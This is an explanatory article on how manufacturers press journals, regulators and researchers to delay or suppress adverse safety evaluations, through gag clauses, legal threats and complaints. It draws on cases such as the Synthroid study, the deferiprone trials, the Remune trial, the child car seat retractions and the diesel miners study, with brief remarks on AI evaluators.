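# How manufacturers press regulators and journals to withhold adverse safety evaluations, and how this applies to AI

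## Who can hold back a safety finding, and what counts as pressure

Most of what the public knows about a product's safety comes from the company that makes it, but outsiders check some of it. University scientists run drug trials, consumer magazines crash-test car seats, and government laboratories test food for bacteria. When such a test finds a problem, the manufacturer has a reason to want the result changed, delayed or left unpublished. It often has some means of achieving this, because several people or organizations handle a result before it reaches the public. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, where companies control much of the access that outside testers need.

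An *independent evaluation* is a product test or study whose methods and conclusions the manufacturer does not control, even if it supplied money, data or access. An *adverse finding* is a result suggesting that a product is less safe or less effective than its maker says or its users assume. A *gatekeeper* is a body that decides whether a finding reaches the public, such as a journal, regulator, research agency or court.

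A company that buries its own trial data is not doing the same thing as one that blocks outside researchers. *Freedom of Science* (Ziegler, Schnell and colleagues, 2013) describes the first practice as widely known among drug companies, and the second as less common, or at least less often reported. They also need different remedies. Hidden internal data call for a duty to disclose, since nobody outside the company knows what is there. When outside researchers already have a finding and want to publish it, the remedy depends on who can stop them. Sponsored research is a borderline case. If the sponsor holds the only full copy of the data and decides whether anything is published, the evaluation is not independent, regardless of who signs the paper. Both practices are among the ways companies try to influence science, which *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021),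 drawing on 68 publications, found that eight corporate sectors had done repeatedly.

### From test to release

Suppose a university laboratory finds that a blood glucose meter gives wrong readings, which can lead a patient with diabetes to inject the wrong dose of insulin. The finding can fail to reach patients at any of these points.

| Stage | Who can stop the finding | What the manufacturer can do there |
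|---|---|---|
| Data | Whoever holds the data or controls access to the product | Refuse access, or attach conditions to it |
| Draft | The authors and their employer | Supply missing facts; lean on the employer or the funding |
| Sponsor's review | The sponsor, if the contract gives it a say | Comment, ask for time to file a patent, object, refuse consent |
| Journal | The editor | Point out errors to the editor; threaten to sue |
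| Agency | Officials, their political superiors, courts | Comment, claim confidentiality, lobby, sue |
| After release | The editor or a court, by withdrawing it | Reply in print, request a correction or retraction, sue |

Sponsor review occurs only when the manufacturer or a rival paid for the work. Sponsors commonly get a *pre-publication review*, a period in which the company can read the draft and comment, ask for changes or object. *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allowed the sponsor a fixed period, for example 30 to 60 days, to file for patents. The editors said that the sponsor must not obstruct publication of the full results, directly or indirectly, and that they would refuse studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They wrote that researchers accept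 worse terms because they know the sponsor can find someone else who will. The sponsor of one study of thyroid drugs delayed publication of an unwelcome result. In January 2026, the committee added that research agreements should expressly guarantee authors access to the supporting data (ICMJE, 2026).

A journal's editor reads the manuscript and either rejects it or sends it for *peer review*, in which experts, usually from outside the staff, criticise it in writing. The editor considers their advice and decides whether to publish, often after a round of revision. Many medical journals follow ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), which give editors full authority over content and timing, including the power to reject an accepted paper if concerns arise about its integrity. They also forbid editors to tell outsiders that a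 manuscript exists. A manufacturer with no part in the study should therefore not see it before publication unless the authors share a draft. Once a journal has accepted a paper, its policy may bar the authors from sharing the contents with the manufacturer, though ICMJE allows exceptions where the paper describes a public health hazard such as a serious side effect.

A government agency is more exposed to pressure because it answers to politicians and holds companies' confidential data. The law may also require it to consult the manufacturer before issuing a warning, as it did for an infant sleeper in the United States.

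Some evaluators can publish without outside approval. A consumer magazine prints its own tests, and a scientist can post a *preprint*, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, in an online archive. This leaves the manufacturer fewer places to apply pressure, but it also leaves fewer people who can catch a mistake.

### What journals do about published errors

A *correction* is a notice that fixes an error without withdrawing the paper. Journals usually issue one when the error does not change the direction or implications of the results. An *expression of concern* warns readers that a paper may be unreliable while the journal is still investigating. A *retraction* formally withdraws a paper as unreliable, but the paper stays available, labelled as retracted. ICMJE also permits an editor to retract a paper and publish a corrected version in its place if an honest mistake changes the conclusions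 but the underlying science is sound.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, revised its guidance on these notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE now recommends an expression of concern when a credible problem will take some time, such as several months, to resolve. The editor may later clear, correct or retract the paper, or report that the problem could not be resolved. COPE set no deadline for retractions beyond "as soon as possible". One scientist who hunts for faulty papers complained that this was too vague, since a notice can take many months to appear even after the decision. A manufacturer with a sound complaint can therefore wait a long time for a resolution, and a good paper can carry an expression of concern prompted by a weak complaint for just as long.

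Deciding which remedy fits takes judgement. In 2024 a study in the journal *Chemosphere* reported flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils and estimated that users' exposure to one of them was close to the US safety reference level. Joe Schwarcz, a scientist at McGill University in Canada, explained in a blog post that the study contained a multiplication error. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* reported that the correct figure was a tenth of the reference level. The authors corrected the paper, and one of them told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the error did not affect the study's conclusions, though a spatula manufacturer might reasonably disagree. Schwarcz thought the risk was too small to justify throwing his utensils away, but agreed that the chemicals should not have been there.

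### Correction and pressure

A manufacturer may properly do what Schwarcz did. It may show that a number is wrong, ask for a correction, publish contrary data, or write a letter that the authors answer in print. It may also ask the author or agency to redact a real trade secret, which means removing it and publishing the rest. Pressure is an attempt to prevent or delay publication by means other than showing that the finding is wrong. A lawsuit or a threatened loss of funding, unlike proof of an error, works equally well against a true finding.

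Four questions help to sort one from the other.

- **Does the complaint name a specific error?** A wrong test speed or a mishandled sample is something a third person can check. A general charge that a study is flawed or misleading is not. ICMJE excludes matters of debate and evolving methods from its definition of error, and sends them to the letters page.
- **Does it ask for correction or for silence?** A company that wants a figure put right is still content for the study to exist. A demand that nobody cite the results is a demand for silence. Retraction falls in between, and is a fair request only when the alleged error would sink the conclusions.
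- **Is it made in public?** Private contact is often innocent, and comments on an unpublished draft have to be private. It is a worse sign if the company would not want its letter printed beside the authors' answer.
- **Does it threaten a cost unrelated to accuracy?** Legal fees are the plainest example. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a small institute may be unable to recover the cost of its defence even after winning, so that a few such suits could ruin it.

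The last question probably deserves the most weight, since a company can get past the other three by careful wording. The case that prompted the article by Ziegler and colleagues fails at least two of the four. A German institute had used money from one manufacturer to compare the accuracy of many glucose meters, and its paper disclosed the funding. Another manufacturer and its resellers sent the author and his institute cease-and-desist letters demanding that the paper be withdrawn and the results not cited. Lutz Heinemann, one of the five people who wrote the article about the case, had also co-written the journal's editorial defending the paper, so their account is partisan. They concede that the company had a real grievance, because competitors were using the results in their advertising, but say it should have sued the competitors over the advertisements and sent the journal a letter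 or new data.

Some cases are hard because a single letter can both allege an error and make a threat. Ziegler and colleagues also mention a German manufacturer that objected to a Danish trial of a starch solution for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company alleged that the article contained misleading information and threatened "all appropriate legal steps" if it was not withdrawn and amended. The allegation may or may not have been fair. An editor who receives such a letter has to check the alleged error as if there were no threat, because dismissing the letter as bullying would leave a possible mistake in print.

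Motive is also a poor guide to what counts as pressure, as a dispute over child car seats suggests. A 2007 paper in the journal *Injury Prevention* found that children aged one to two were five times likelier to be seriously injured in a crash in forward-facing seats than in rear-facing ones. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited it in 2011 when it advised parents to keep children rear-facing until two. A family later sued the seat maker Dorel over a child hurt in a forward-facing seat, and Dorel hired a biostatistician, Jeya Padmanaban, to re-examine the study. As Retraction Watch (2017) recounts, Padmanaban could not reproduce the result and wrote to the journal and the authors in February 2016. The authors could not reproduce it either, and believed the original analysis had mishandled the survey weights, which are used to scale a sample up to the population. This error made the sample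 look larger than it was and the result more certain. The journal published an expression of concern in June 2017, a new analysis in November and a retraction in December.

Dorel had every commercial reason to want that paper gone, and its expert was right that the result did not hold up. The complaint was one that others could test, and it went to the authors as well as the editor. The journal also did not have to accept the rest of Padmanaban's case, which was that *forward*-facing seats were about five times safer. The new analysis still leaned towards rear-facing seats, but it had too little statistical power to say by how much. (The paper's first author, who had left academia, stood by the original. A jury had meanwhile ordered Dorel to pay the family $34 million.)

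### The case for hearing the manufacturer first

Manufacturers argue that they should see an adverse finding before the public does, because a false alarm does damage that a later correction may not repair. There is good evidence that false alarms do damage. In 2011, during an outbreak of *E. coli* that killed 50 people, health officials in Hamburg publicly named Spanish cucumbers as the possible source, but the source was fenugreek sprouts. Spanish growers lost perhaps as much as $200 million a week, according to Food Safety News' *German Court* (2015), and a Hamburg court did not decide until 2015 that one wrongly named grower deserved compensation. In the officials' defence, the cucumbers did carry *E. coli*, though of a different strain, as the Los Angeles Times' *A battered Germany recovers from E. coli outbreak* (2011) reported. Waiting for certainty could also have led to more deaths.

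Safety warnings can also harm users. In October 1995 a British drug safety committee warned that some newer contraceptive pills carried a higher risk of blood clots. Thousands of women stopped taking the pill, against official advice to finish the course, and The Independent reported an estimate of 10,000 more abortions than expected. Later estimates still put the clot risk of the newer pills at about twice that of an older type, so the warning was not false. The episode supports wording warnings carefully much more than it supports withholding them.

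The case that best supports the manufacturers is *Consumer Reports* magazine's test of infant car seats. In January 2007 the magazine announced that 10 of 12 seats had protected poorly in simulated crashes. It withdrew the report two weeks later, after the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), supplied information about the speed of the side-impact tests. The magazine had claimed 38 miles per hour, but according to CBS News' *Child Safety Seat Warning Withdrawn*, the regulator said that some of the crashes were equivalent to being struck at more than 70, and that the same seats stayed in their bases when it tested them at 38. The regulator's head said the report had frightened parents and could have put them off using car seats. Two outside experts traced the error mainly to the magazine's decision to develop the test without consulting widely.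 It did so partly because it had long limited contact with government and industry to protect its independence, according to The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007). Discussing the test method with outsiders before publication might well have caught the mistake.

This case gives less support to the claim that a published error is hard to undo. Uri Simonsohn of the Wharton business school examined 5,471 online auctions of six of the seats. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a seat's price fell by about three percent for each place it lost in the false ratings, then returned almost at once to its old level after the retraction. The exception was an Evenflo seat that had also failed a different test, which the magazine had not yet disowned. Simonsohn cautioned that the circumstances were unusual. The source was highly trusted, it gave buyers a compelling reason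 to ignore the first report, and the retraction drew more than twice as many local newspaper articles as the original. A correction in an obscure journal would get far less coverage.

The car seat episode supports a short hearing on facts and methods, after which the evaluator is free to publish, but it does not support a veto. Evenflo had disputed the magazine's tests immediately, and in March 2007 *Consumer Reports* also dropped its call for a recall of the company's Discovery seat, because regulators disputed how it had judged the seat against the federal standard. Eleven months later, Evenflo recalled a million of the seats, according to CBS News' *Evenflo Recalls 1 Million Car Seats*. Tests by Evenflo and the regulator had found that the Discovery could separate from its base in a high-impact side collision.

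## Contracts that let a company delay or veto publication

A company can block a finding from being published much more easily if the evaluator has already agreed to let it. A *gag clause* is a contract term that lets a company forbid or delay publication of results. Researchers sign these clauses before testing begins, when both sides may expect good results, so the clause can look like a formality.

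### How each term works once the result is bad

A right to approve the manuscript is a veto, because the company can refuse without showing that anything is wrong with the study. In *Corporate-sponsored research contracts*, an editorial in a dental journal, Simonsen (1996) accepted that such a clause gives a manufacturer a contractual right to block publication, but urged manufacturers to drop the clause. A confidentiality clause that covers the data has the same effect. It also stops the researchers from telling colleagues what they found, which makes it hard for anyone else to support them.

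A right to review, which AI companies have also negotiated with outside evaluators, is much milder, at least on paper. If the review ends on a fixed date and the authors may ignore the comments, the manufacturer gets a short hearing, which it can fairly ask for. Without a deadline, the company can delay publication by raising new objections to every revision. Some contracts also require the authors to follow the company's comments, which gives it control of the text without a formal veto.

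Ownership of the data matters most in large trials, because each hospital sees only its own patients while the sponsor collects the results from every hospital. Researchers who cannot get the full data may have little to publish, even if their contract guarantees the right to publish. A contract that lets the company end the trial at any time also lets it stop the study before a worrying result is confirmed.

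Clauses on damages and arbitration help a company enforce the contract's other terms. *Arbitration* is a private hearing whose outcome binds both sides. The company can base its claim on lost sales or a lower share price, so the sum may be far more than a scientist can afford. The researcher's next step then depends largely on whether the employer will pay for a defence.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid drugs

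In 1987 Flint Laboratories wanted proof that Synthroid, its brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, was better than its competitors. Synthroid dominated a $600-million-a-year market, helped by its maker's claims that other versions were not *bioequivalent*, meaning they did not deliver the same amount of hormone into the blood at the same rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no approved standard for checking this. Flint approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had recently published a letter favouring the brand-name products. Drummond Rennie, who worked at UCSF and was a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, told the story in an editorial, *Thyroid Storm* (1997).

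Dong signed the contract in May 1988. It made the data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. University policy forbade such a veto and allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if there was a patent to file. But UCSF did not yet review all such contracts centrally, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

Boots Pharmaceuticals then took over Flint and sent representatives to check on the work about three times a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997), the company paid $250,000 for the study, in which 22 women with underactive thyroids took each of four products in random order. At the end of 1990, Dong sent Boots results showing that all four products were bioequivalent.

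Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of faults in the choice of patients, the laboratory tests and the statistics, including failures to take steps that the agreed protocol had never required. It complained to the university's chancellor, vice chancellors and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. Boots also alleged breaches of research ethics, but when UCSF asked for specific charges to investigate, the company did not reply. Dong's team made many changes to accommodate Boots before deciding to publish anyway.

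JAMA received the paper in April 1994, sent it to five reviewers and accepted it that November. On 13 January 1995, twelve days before the publication date, Dong withdrew it. A university lawyer had earlier reassured her that such clauses had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer told her that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Boots was preparing to sell its drug business, and UCSF feared a large claim for damages. Rennie thought UCSF should have asked a court whether the clause was valid, and doubted that Boots would have sued, given the publicity.

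The contract did not stop the company from using the data itself. In July 1995 three of its employees published a 16-page reanalysis of Dong's results. The reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the people who had done the study. It appeared in a new journal where one of the three, Gilbert Mayor, was an associate editor. By then the German company BASF had bought the business for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

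The Wall Street Journal exposed the affair in April 1996. That November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by promoting Synthroid as superior based on a short study in healthy volunteers. The agency noted that Knoll had the results of a more suitable study, Dong's, and had not disclosed them. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block the paper, and JAMA published it on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged. The same issue carried an apology from Knoll for the delay and a letter disputing the paper's conclusions. Knoll later paid more than $100 million to settle claims by patients, insurers and state governments.

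Dong's team estimated that patients and insurers would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for cheaper versions. Multiplied by the six years from result to publication, this gives the figure of more than $2 billion that newspapers reported as the cost of the delay. That is probably too high as a measure of what the gag clause cost. The clause kept the paper out of print for 27 months, which comes to about $800 million at the same rate, and doctors would not have switched half their patients overnight. (The rest of the delay came from the dispute that preceded it, in which the clause may well have made the authors more cautious.)

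Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, said that he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". His objection rested on a serious scientific point. Rennie conceded that average levels of thyrotropin, the hormone doctors use to monitor treatment, were similar on the four products but that individual patients' levels differed. Some doctors might therefore hesitate to switch a patient who was doing well. One specialist told the Los Angeles Times that patients should stay on whatever they were taking. But Knoll could have made this argument in a letter to the journal in 1995, as it did in 1997.

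The case is weaker evidence about safety than its fame suggests, because Dong did not find that Synthroid was dangerous and there is no sign that the delay injured anyone. The delay's main cost was financial. The case does show that Boots could use a veto agreed in 1988 to stop a peer-reviewed paper in 1995, over its authors' objections and against their university's written policy. The clause covered all data from the study, so it would also have covered evidence of a dangerous side effect, though we don't know whether Boots would have used it for that.

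### Two cases closer to safety

In the 1990s, Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing the drug deferiprone in two trials supported by its manufacturer, Apotex. The drug was meant to remove the harmful amounts of iron that frequent transfusions leave in patients with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. In early 1996 she saw signs that it stopped working in some patients, and the hospital's ethics board told her to inform the participants. On 24 May, four days after she submitted new consent forms, Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else. In February 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver, and Apotex sent more warnings.

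The most detailed account comes from three academics whom the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) appointed to investigate. CAUT had already intervened on Olivieri's behalf, but the panel worked from hundreds of original documents. Olivieri's contract for one trial let Apotex control the data until a year after the trial ended, in line with University of Toronto policy. But both risks emerged in the other trial, whose contract had no confidentiality clause, so Apotex had no contractual basis for its warnings about those data. The people involved do not seem to have realised this. Olivieri at first withdrew a conference paper on legal advice, but presented it after learning that a former collaborator and an Apotex employee were to report at the same meeting that the drug was safe and effective.

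Apotex said that there was a scientific disagreement and that it could not let her give patients a conclusion it believed was wrong. It later also accused her of violating the trial protocols. CAUT's investigators answered that other experts did not have to agree with her. They argued that if a doctor has reasonable grounds to believe there is a risk, participants must be told, or their consent to continue is not informed. This seems right for trial participants, who cannot wait for a journal to settle the dispute.

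A separate review for the hospital had faulted Olivieri for failing to report the second risk to the ethics board. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) recounts that Ontario's medical regulator examined the hospital's complaints with independent experts and cleared her in December 2001. The FDA refused to approve the drug in 2009 for lack of evidence but approved it in 2011, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA approves ApoPharma's Ferriprox to treat patients with iron overload*. The approval covered patients for whom earlier treatment had not worked well enough (FDA, 2011). The drug Apotex was defending therefore had some value, but that does not justify keeping the risks from people who were taking it.

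James Kahn, an AIDS researcher at UCSF, led a trial of Remune, a vaccine meant to strengthen the immune systems of people who already had HIV. The trial enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 sites. In May 1999, an independent safety board recommended stopping it because the vaccine showed no clinical benefit. The vaccine's maker, Immune Response, held the complete data. *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access* (Morton, 2000) reports that the company offered the researchers access only if it could approve the content of anything they published. They refused and wrote their paper from the data prepared for the safety board, which they said covered 95 percent of the cases in which patients had got worse.

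UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000) describes the review that followed. The researchers sent a draft on 4 July, received comments on 8 August and returned a revised version on 23 August. On 1 September the company began arbitration to block publication. It sought $7 million to $10 million in damages. JAMA published the paper on 1 November. The company's shares fell 24 percent that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immune Response Shares Fall 24%*.

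Immune Response argued that data from other sites were confidential and that all the investigators should have had a chance to review and agree on the manuscript. UCSF replied that the company had refused to supply the investigators' addresses. The company also wanted the paper to include its own analysis of about 250 patients who had more frequent blood tests, in which Remune seemed to reduce the amount of virus. The researchers objected that the company had chosen the time points after seeing the data. At least one outside specialist thought the researchers should have printed the analysis and let readers judge.

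The company's best argument was that the trial might have missed a real benefit. James (2000), in *Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study*, pointed out that better HIV drugs had arrived after the trial was designed. The planners expected 6 percent of patients a year to develop AIDS or die, but by the original definition only 0.73 percent did. With so few cases, "no benefit found" was a fairer summary than the headlines saying that the vaccine did not work. That would have justified a cautious paragraph in the paper, but not blocking its publication.

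Immune Response dropped its demand for damages in September 2001, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001). Kahn fared better than Dong at the same university, probably because UCSF's lawyer could point to clear language in three documents giving the researchers the right to publish, and because the university backed them in public. But the researchers still did not have the full data when the paper appeared.

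### How common the clauses are

Contracts are usually private, so researchers have counted restrictions in trial *protocols*, the detailed plans that go to ethics committees. Gornall (2009) explained in *Industry attack on academics* that the first team to do this worked in Denmark because it could not obtain protocols in the UK.

*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), the Danish version of that team's JAMA paper, examined 44 company-initiated trials approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them (50 percent), the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other constraints, such as a right to review the manuscript. In 16 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, and in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. Health Care Renewal's *Evidence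 About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) reported that 61 percent of 44 protocols from 2004 gave the sponsor ownership of the data or approval of the manuscript.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 had protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of the 456 (86 percent, or 61 percent of all 647 trials) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. The wording was often so vague that the team had to merge vetoes and simple review rights into one category, so these figures don't show how many companies could veto publication.

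Later trials look similar. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, obtained documents for 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. They separated the types of control more finely:

| Term | Trials, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Any restriction on publication | 30 |
| Company may review papers or presentations | 30 |
| No publication for a set period | 22 |
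| Company may delay publication | 21 |
| Investigators must comply with the company's comments | 13 |
| Company may stop the trial for any reason | 23 |

Restrictions appeared in 29 of the 32 trials that a company fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten with partial industry support. None of the patient consent forms mentioned the restrictions. The sample is small and more than a decade old, and standards may have changed since.

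Kasenda and colleagues counted how often companies had these rights but did not ask whether any company had used them. Their figures do allow a rough check. Journals had published 61 percent of the trials with a veto or review right and 72 percent of those with no restriction. Only 39 trials had no restriction, so the difference could easily be chance.

Companies also have less confrontational ways to influence a paper. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* found that an explicit right to approve the paper was the sponsor's main form of influence in only three of 69 trials. In 56, the sponsor had a co-author on the paper, who could contest any sentence without a veto.

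Readers of the papers rarely learn of the restrictions. Among published trials whose agreements Kasenda and colleagues could check, 197 of 268 papers did not mention the agreements. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of those trials had protocols that contained a restriction. Since September 2008, US law has required disclosure of agreements that restrict a trial's lead investigator, but it does not forbid them. *Characterizing sponsor-imposed restrictions on disclosing results of clinical trials* (Williams, Tse and Zarin, 2009) reports that the public trial registry distinguishes, for example, delays of up to 60 days from longer ones.

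Some short delays are reasonable. Like ICMJE, Kasenda and colleagues accept a pause for patent filing, and they add that one hospital's results can mislead if it publishes them while the whole trial is still running. Neither reason supports a permanent veto, because the first no longer applies once the patent is filed and the second no longer applies once the trial ends.

### Clauses that bind buyers and users

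A company can also restrict its customers. Some software licences forbid them to publish results from *benchmarks*, standard tests of speed or accuracy, without the maker's consent. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by banning such publication in its licence.

As software makers argue, a careless or hostile tester can make any product look bad by setting it up wrongly, but companies can address this risk without a veto over publication. Amazon's cloud-computing terms, for example, have let customers publish benchmarks if they give enough detail for others to repeat the test and allow Amazon to test their products in return.

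A ban on publishing benchmarks can also hide the drawbacks of a safety measure. In August 2018 Intel attached such a ban to an update that fixed a security flaw in its processors, when customers wanted to know how much the fix would slow their machines. Programmers protested, and Intel removed the ban within days.

American law only partly limits these clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using one because its wording was deceptive, but the court did not outlaw benchmark bans in general. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from reviewing or assessing a product. It does not cover negotiated contracts, which large business customers often have.

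Many vendors of electronic health record software had contracts that treated screenshots and other details of the software as confidential. A doctor who noticed that a screen made two patients' drug orders easy to confuse could breach the contract by sending a screenshot to colleagues at other hospitals. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, warned that such clauses discouraged users from sharing safety information. Vendors said they were protecting their designs from competitors.

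Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, developers that want federal certification for their health-record software may not restrict communication about its usability, security, users' experiences and several related subjects. Developers have a commercial reason to seek certification because federal payment programmes push doctors and hospitals to use certified products. A 2020 rule implementing the act gave the strongest protection to reports of hazards and adverse events made to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations (which collect and study reports of medical errors). Developers may not restrict these reports at all. They also may not enforce old contract terms that conflict with the rule.

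The 2020 rule gave weaker protection to communication with the press, journals or other hospitals. It let developers restrict disclosure of parts of the software that users do not see, and of unreleased products still in testing. Developers could also place some limits on screenshots and protect their intellectual property, though not by blocking fair use. Even the most strongly protected reports may therefore not reach the public, particularly since the law keeps much of what patient safety organisations receive confidential.

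The ban also does not cover uncertified products, which can include an AI diagnostic tool that a hospital buys separately. The government can withdraw a developer's certification for breaking the rule, but the Act does not give a silenced doctor a right to sue, and it does not stop a hospital from ordering its own staff to keep quiet.

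## Complaints to journals

A manufacturer that did not pay for a study usually has no contract with the researchers and so cannot block publication. It can still ask a journal to hold back or withdraw the paper. Anyone may make such a request, and a company that has found a real mistake should. The editor then has to judge the science, sometimes after receiving a letter from the company's lawyer.

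### From the letter to the decision

A complaint may come from a company scientist, a hired expert or a law firm. The company may send it to the journal's editor, the publisher, the society that owns the journal or the author's employer, as Boots did when it complained to Betty Dong's university. An editor worries mainly about whether the paper is right, while the others also have money and reputations to protect and know less about the study.

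According to Science Editor (2024), a magazine for people who run journals, a lawyer who writes to a journal usually argues that the journal is wrong and has harmed the client, calls for some action, and threatens further steps if the journal does nothing. The alleged harm may be defamation or interference with the client's business.

COPE, the body that advises journal editors, sets out what an editor should do with a critique that someone submits for publication. The steps in COPE's *Handling post-publication critiques*, a flowchart from 2021, are roughly these:

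1. Check whether the critique attacks people instead of the article. If it may be defamatory, take advice or let the critic remove the offending parts.
2. Ask for evidence if the critic has supplied none. Reject the critique if the point is trivial, wrong or unsupported.
3. Decide who should handle it, since the editor and reviewers who approved the paper may have a conflict of interest.
4. Send a valid critique to the authors with a deadline. If they do not answer, publish it anyway and explain the missing reply.
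5. Consider sending the reply to reviewers too, and ideally publish both together. Each side gets one article, so that the exchange ends.
6. Correct or retract the original paper if the critique has exposed an error that calls for it.

If a company demands a retraction but doesn't want to publish anything itself, the editor judges the demand against the grounds for retraction. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists the current grounds, which include clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, misconduct, and failure to disclose a major conflict of interest. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) leave the final decision to the editor, partly to limit the influence of business interests, but make an exception if the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The publisher may help to investigate and may recommend an outcome.

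The grounds in COPE's previous guidelines (2020) also included a "serious legal issue" such as libel. This gives a company some reason to phrase a scientific disagreement as a legal one. In individual cases, COPE has advised editors threatened with defamation proceedings to consult their lawyers first. In another case, it advised that an article should stand until the complainant states exactly what is wrong with it.

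In an anonymous case that an editor brought to COPE for advice, a drug company had sent the journal an 11-page "request for a retraction". The article in question appraised two papers that the company had funded and its employees had written. The company argued that the author had misread the studies. It cited evidence that was not in the two papers, and said word limits had forced its employees to leave it out. It also complained that the author had never contacted its employees.

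COPE's advisers said that an author who appraises published papers does not have to contact the people who wrote them and cannot take unpublished data into account. They suggested that the company correct its own papers and send the journal a letter. The author had also reported that the company was looking at their social media pages, so the advisers told the editor to refer the author to their university for support. The journal sent the complaint to the author, had reviewers assess the complaint and the author's reply, and published one notice correcting minor errors and misleading phrases. It also invited the company to submit a letter with its new data. When the journal last reported to COPE, the company had not replied.

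The company got some sentences corrected, which it was entitled to. It didn't take up the offer of a letter, which suggests that it cared more about removing the article than about answering it, though it may have decided that the correction was enough.

Readers do not always learn who complained. Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, according to Retraction Watch, a retraction notice can name the outsider who raised the concerns, but only with that person's permission. COPE allowed naming so that volunteers who spot bad papers could get credit, but the permission requirement also lets a manufacturer prompt a retraction without being named in the notice.

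### The diesel study

The Diesel Exhaust in Miners Study is the fullest example here of pressure before publication. Two US government bodies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), began planning it in 1992 to find out whether diesel exhaust causes lung cancer. They studied 12,315 workers at eight mines.

The objectors were mainly companies that used diesel engines in their salt, limestone and trona mines (trona is an ore used in glassmaking). They had formed a coalition called the Methane Awareness Resource Group (MARG). A bad result could expose them to regulation and to lawsuits from their own miners. Engine makers played a smaller part. The Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in the case, *Akzo Nobel Inc. v. United States of America* (2012), lists the engine maker Navistar among MARG's members. The Center for Public Integrity's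 *Landmark diesel exhaust study stalled amid industry and congressional objections* reported that the engine makers' trade association also wrote to Congress to support a review of the drafts.

In 1996 MARG began a legal challenge based on a filing error. When a US agency uses an outside advisory panel, it must file the panel's charter with the committee of Congress that oversees the agency. The government had sent one panel's charter to the wrong House committee. That panel had a small role, advising on the study plan at public meetings, and MARG had attended those meetings and commented. In 2000 Richard Haik, a federal judge in Louisiana, gave the correct committee, Education and the Workforce, a veto over the study, as its chairman had requested.

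The appeals court struck down the veto in 2001 as out of proportion to an inadvertent mistake. It told Haik to instead require the agencies to send their drafts to the committee and wait 90 days before publishing anything.

The order caused no trouble for nine years, while the researchers worked. They wrote seven papers. In November 2009 the agencies sent the first four, which covered only methods, to the *Annals of Occupational Hygiene*, along with the court order and a request for confidentiality. The journal accepted them in February 2010. The agencies then gave them to the House committee but not to MARG, which asked Haik to hold the government in contempt of court. He refused, but he gave MARG its own 90 days to review the papers. MARG could comment to the agencies or to Congress but could not share the papers. The journal published them that September.

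The last three papers, which included the results, caused a bigger dispute. In June 2011 MARG asked again for the agencies to be held in contempt. It argued that they had stopped handing over drafts and data in 2005 and had broken the 2001 order by sending manuscripts to journals before the House committee saw them. Two Republican members of the committee also complained to NIOSH. The committee's senior Democrat objected to letting an interested party review the papers at all.

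In August Haik found the government in contempt. He ordered it to hand over all non-confidential documents and data on the study and to pay MARG's legal fees. He also ordered it to tell the journals that they could not distribute the drafts until 90 days after it had complied. Government lawyers estimated that collecting and reviewing the documents would take six months to a year. The 90-day wait no longer had a fixed end, because MARG could always dispute whether the government had handed over everything. The wait had become much like the open-ended sponsor reviews in some research contracts.

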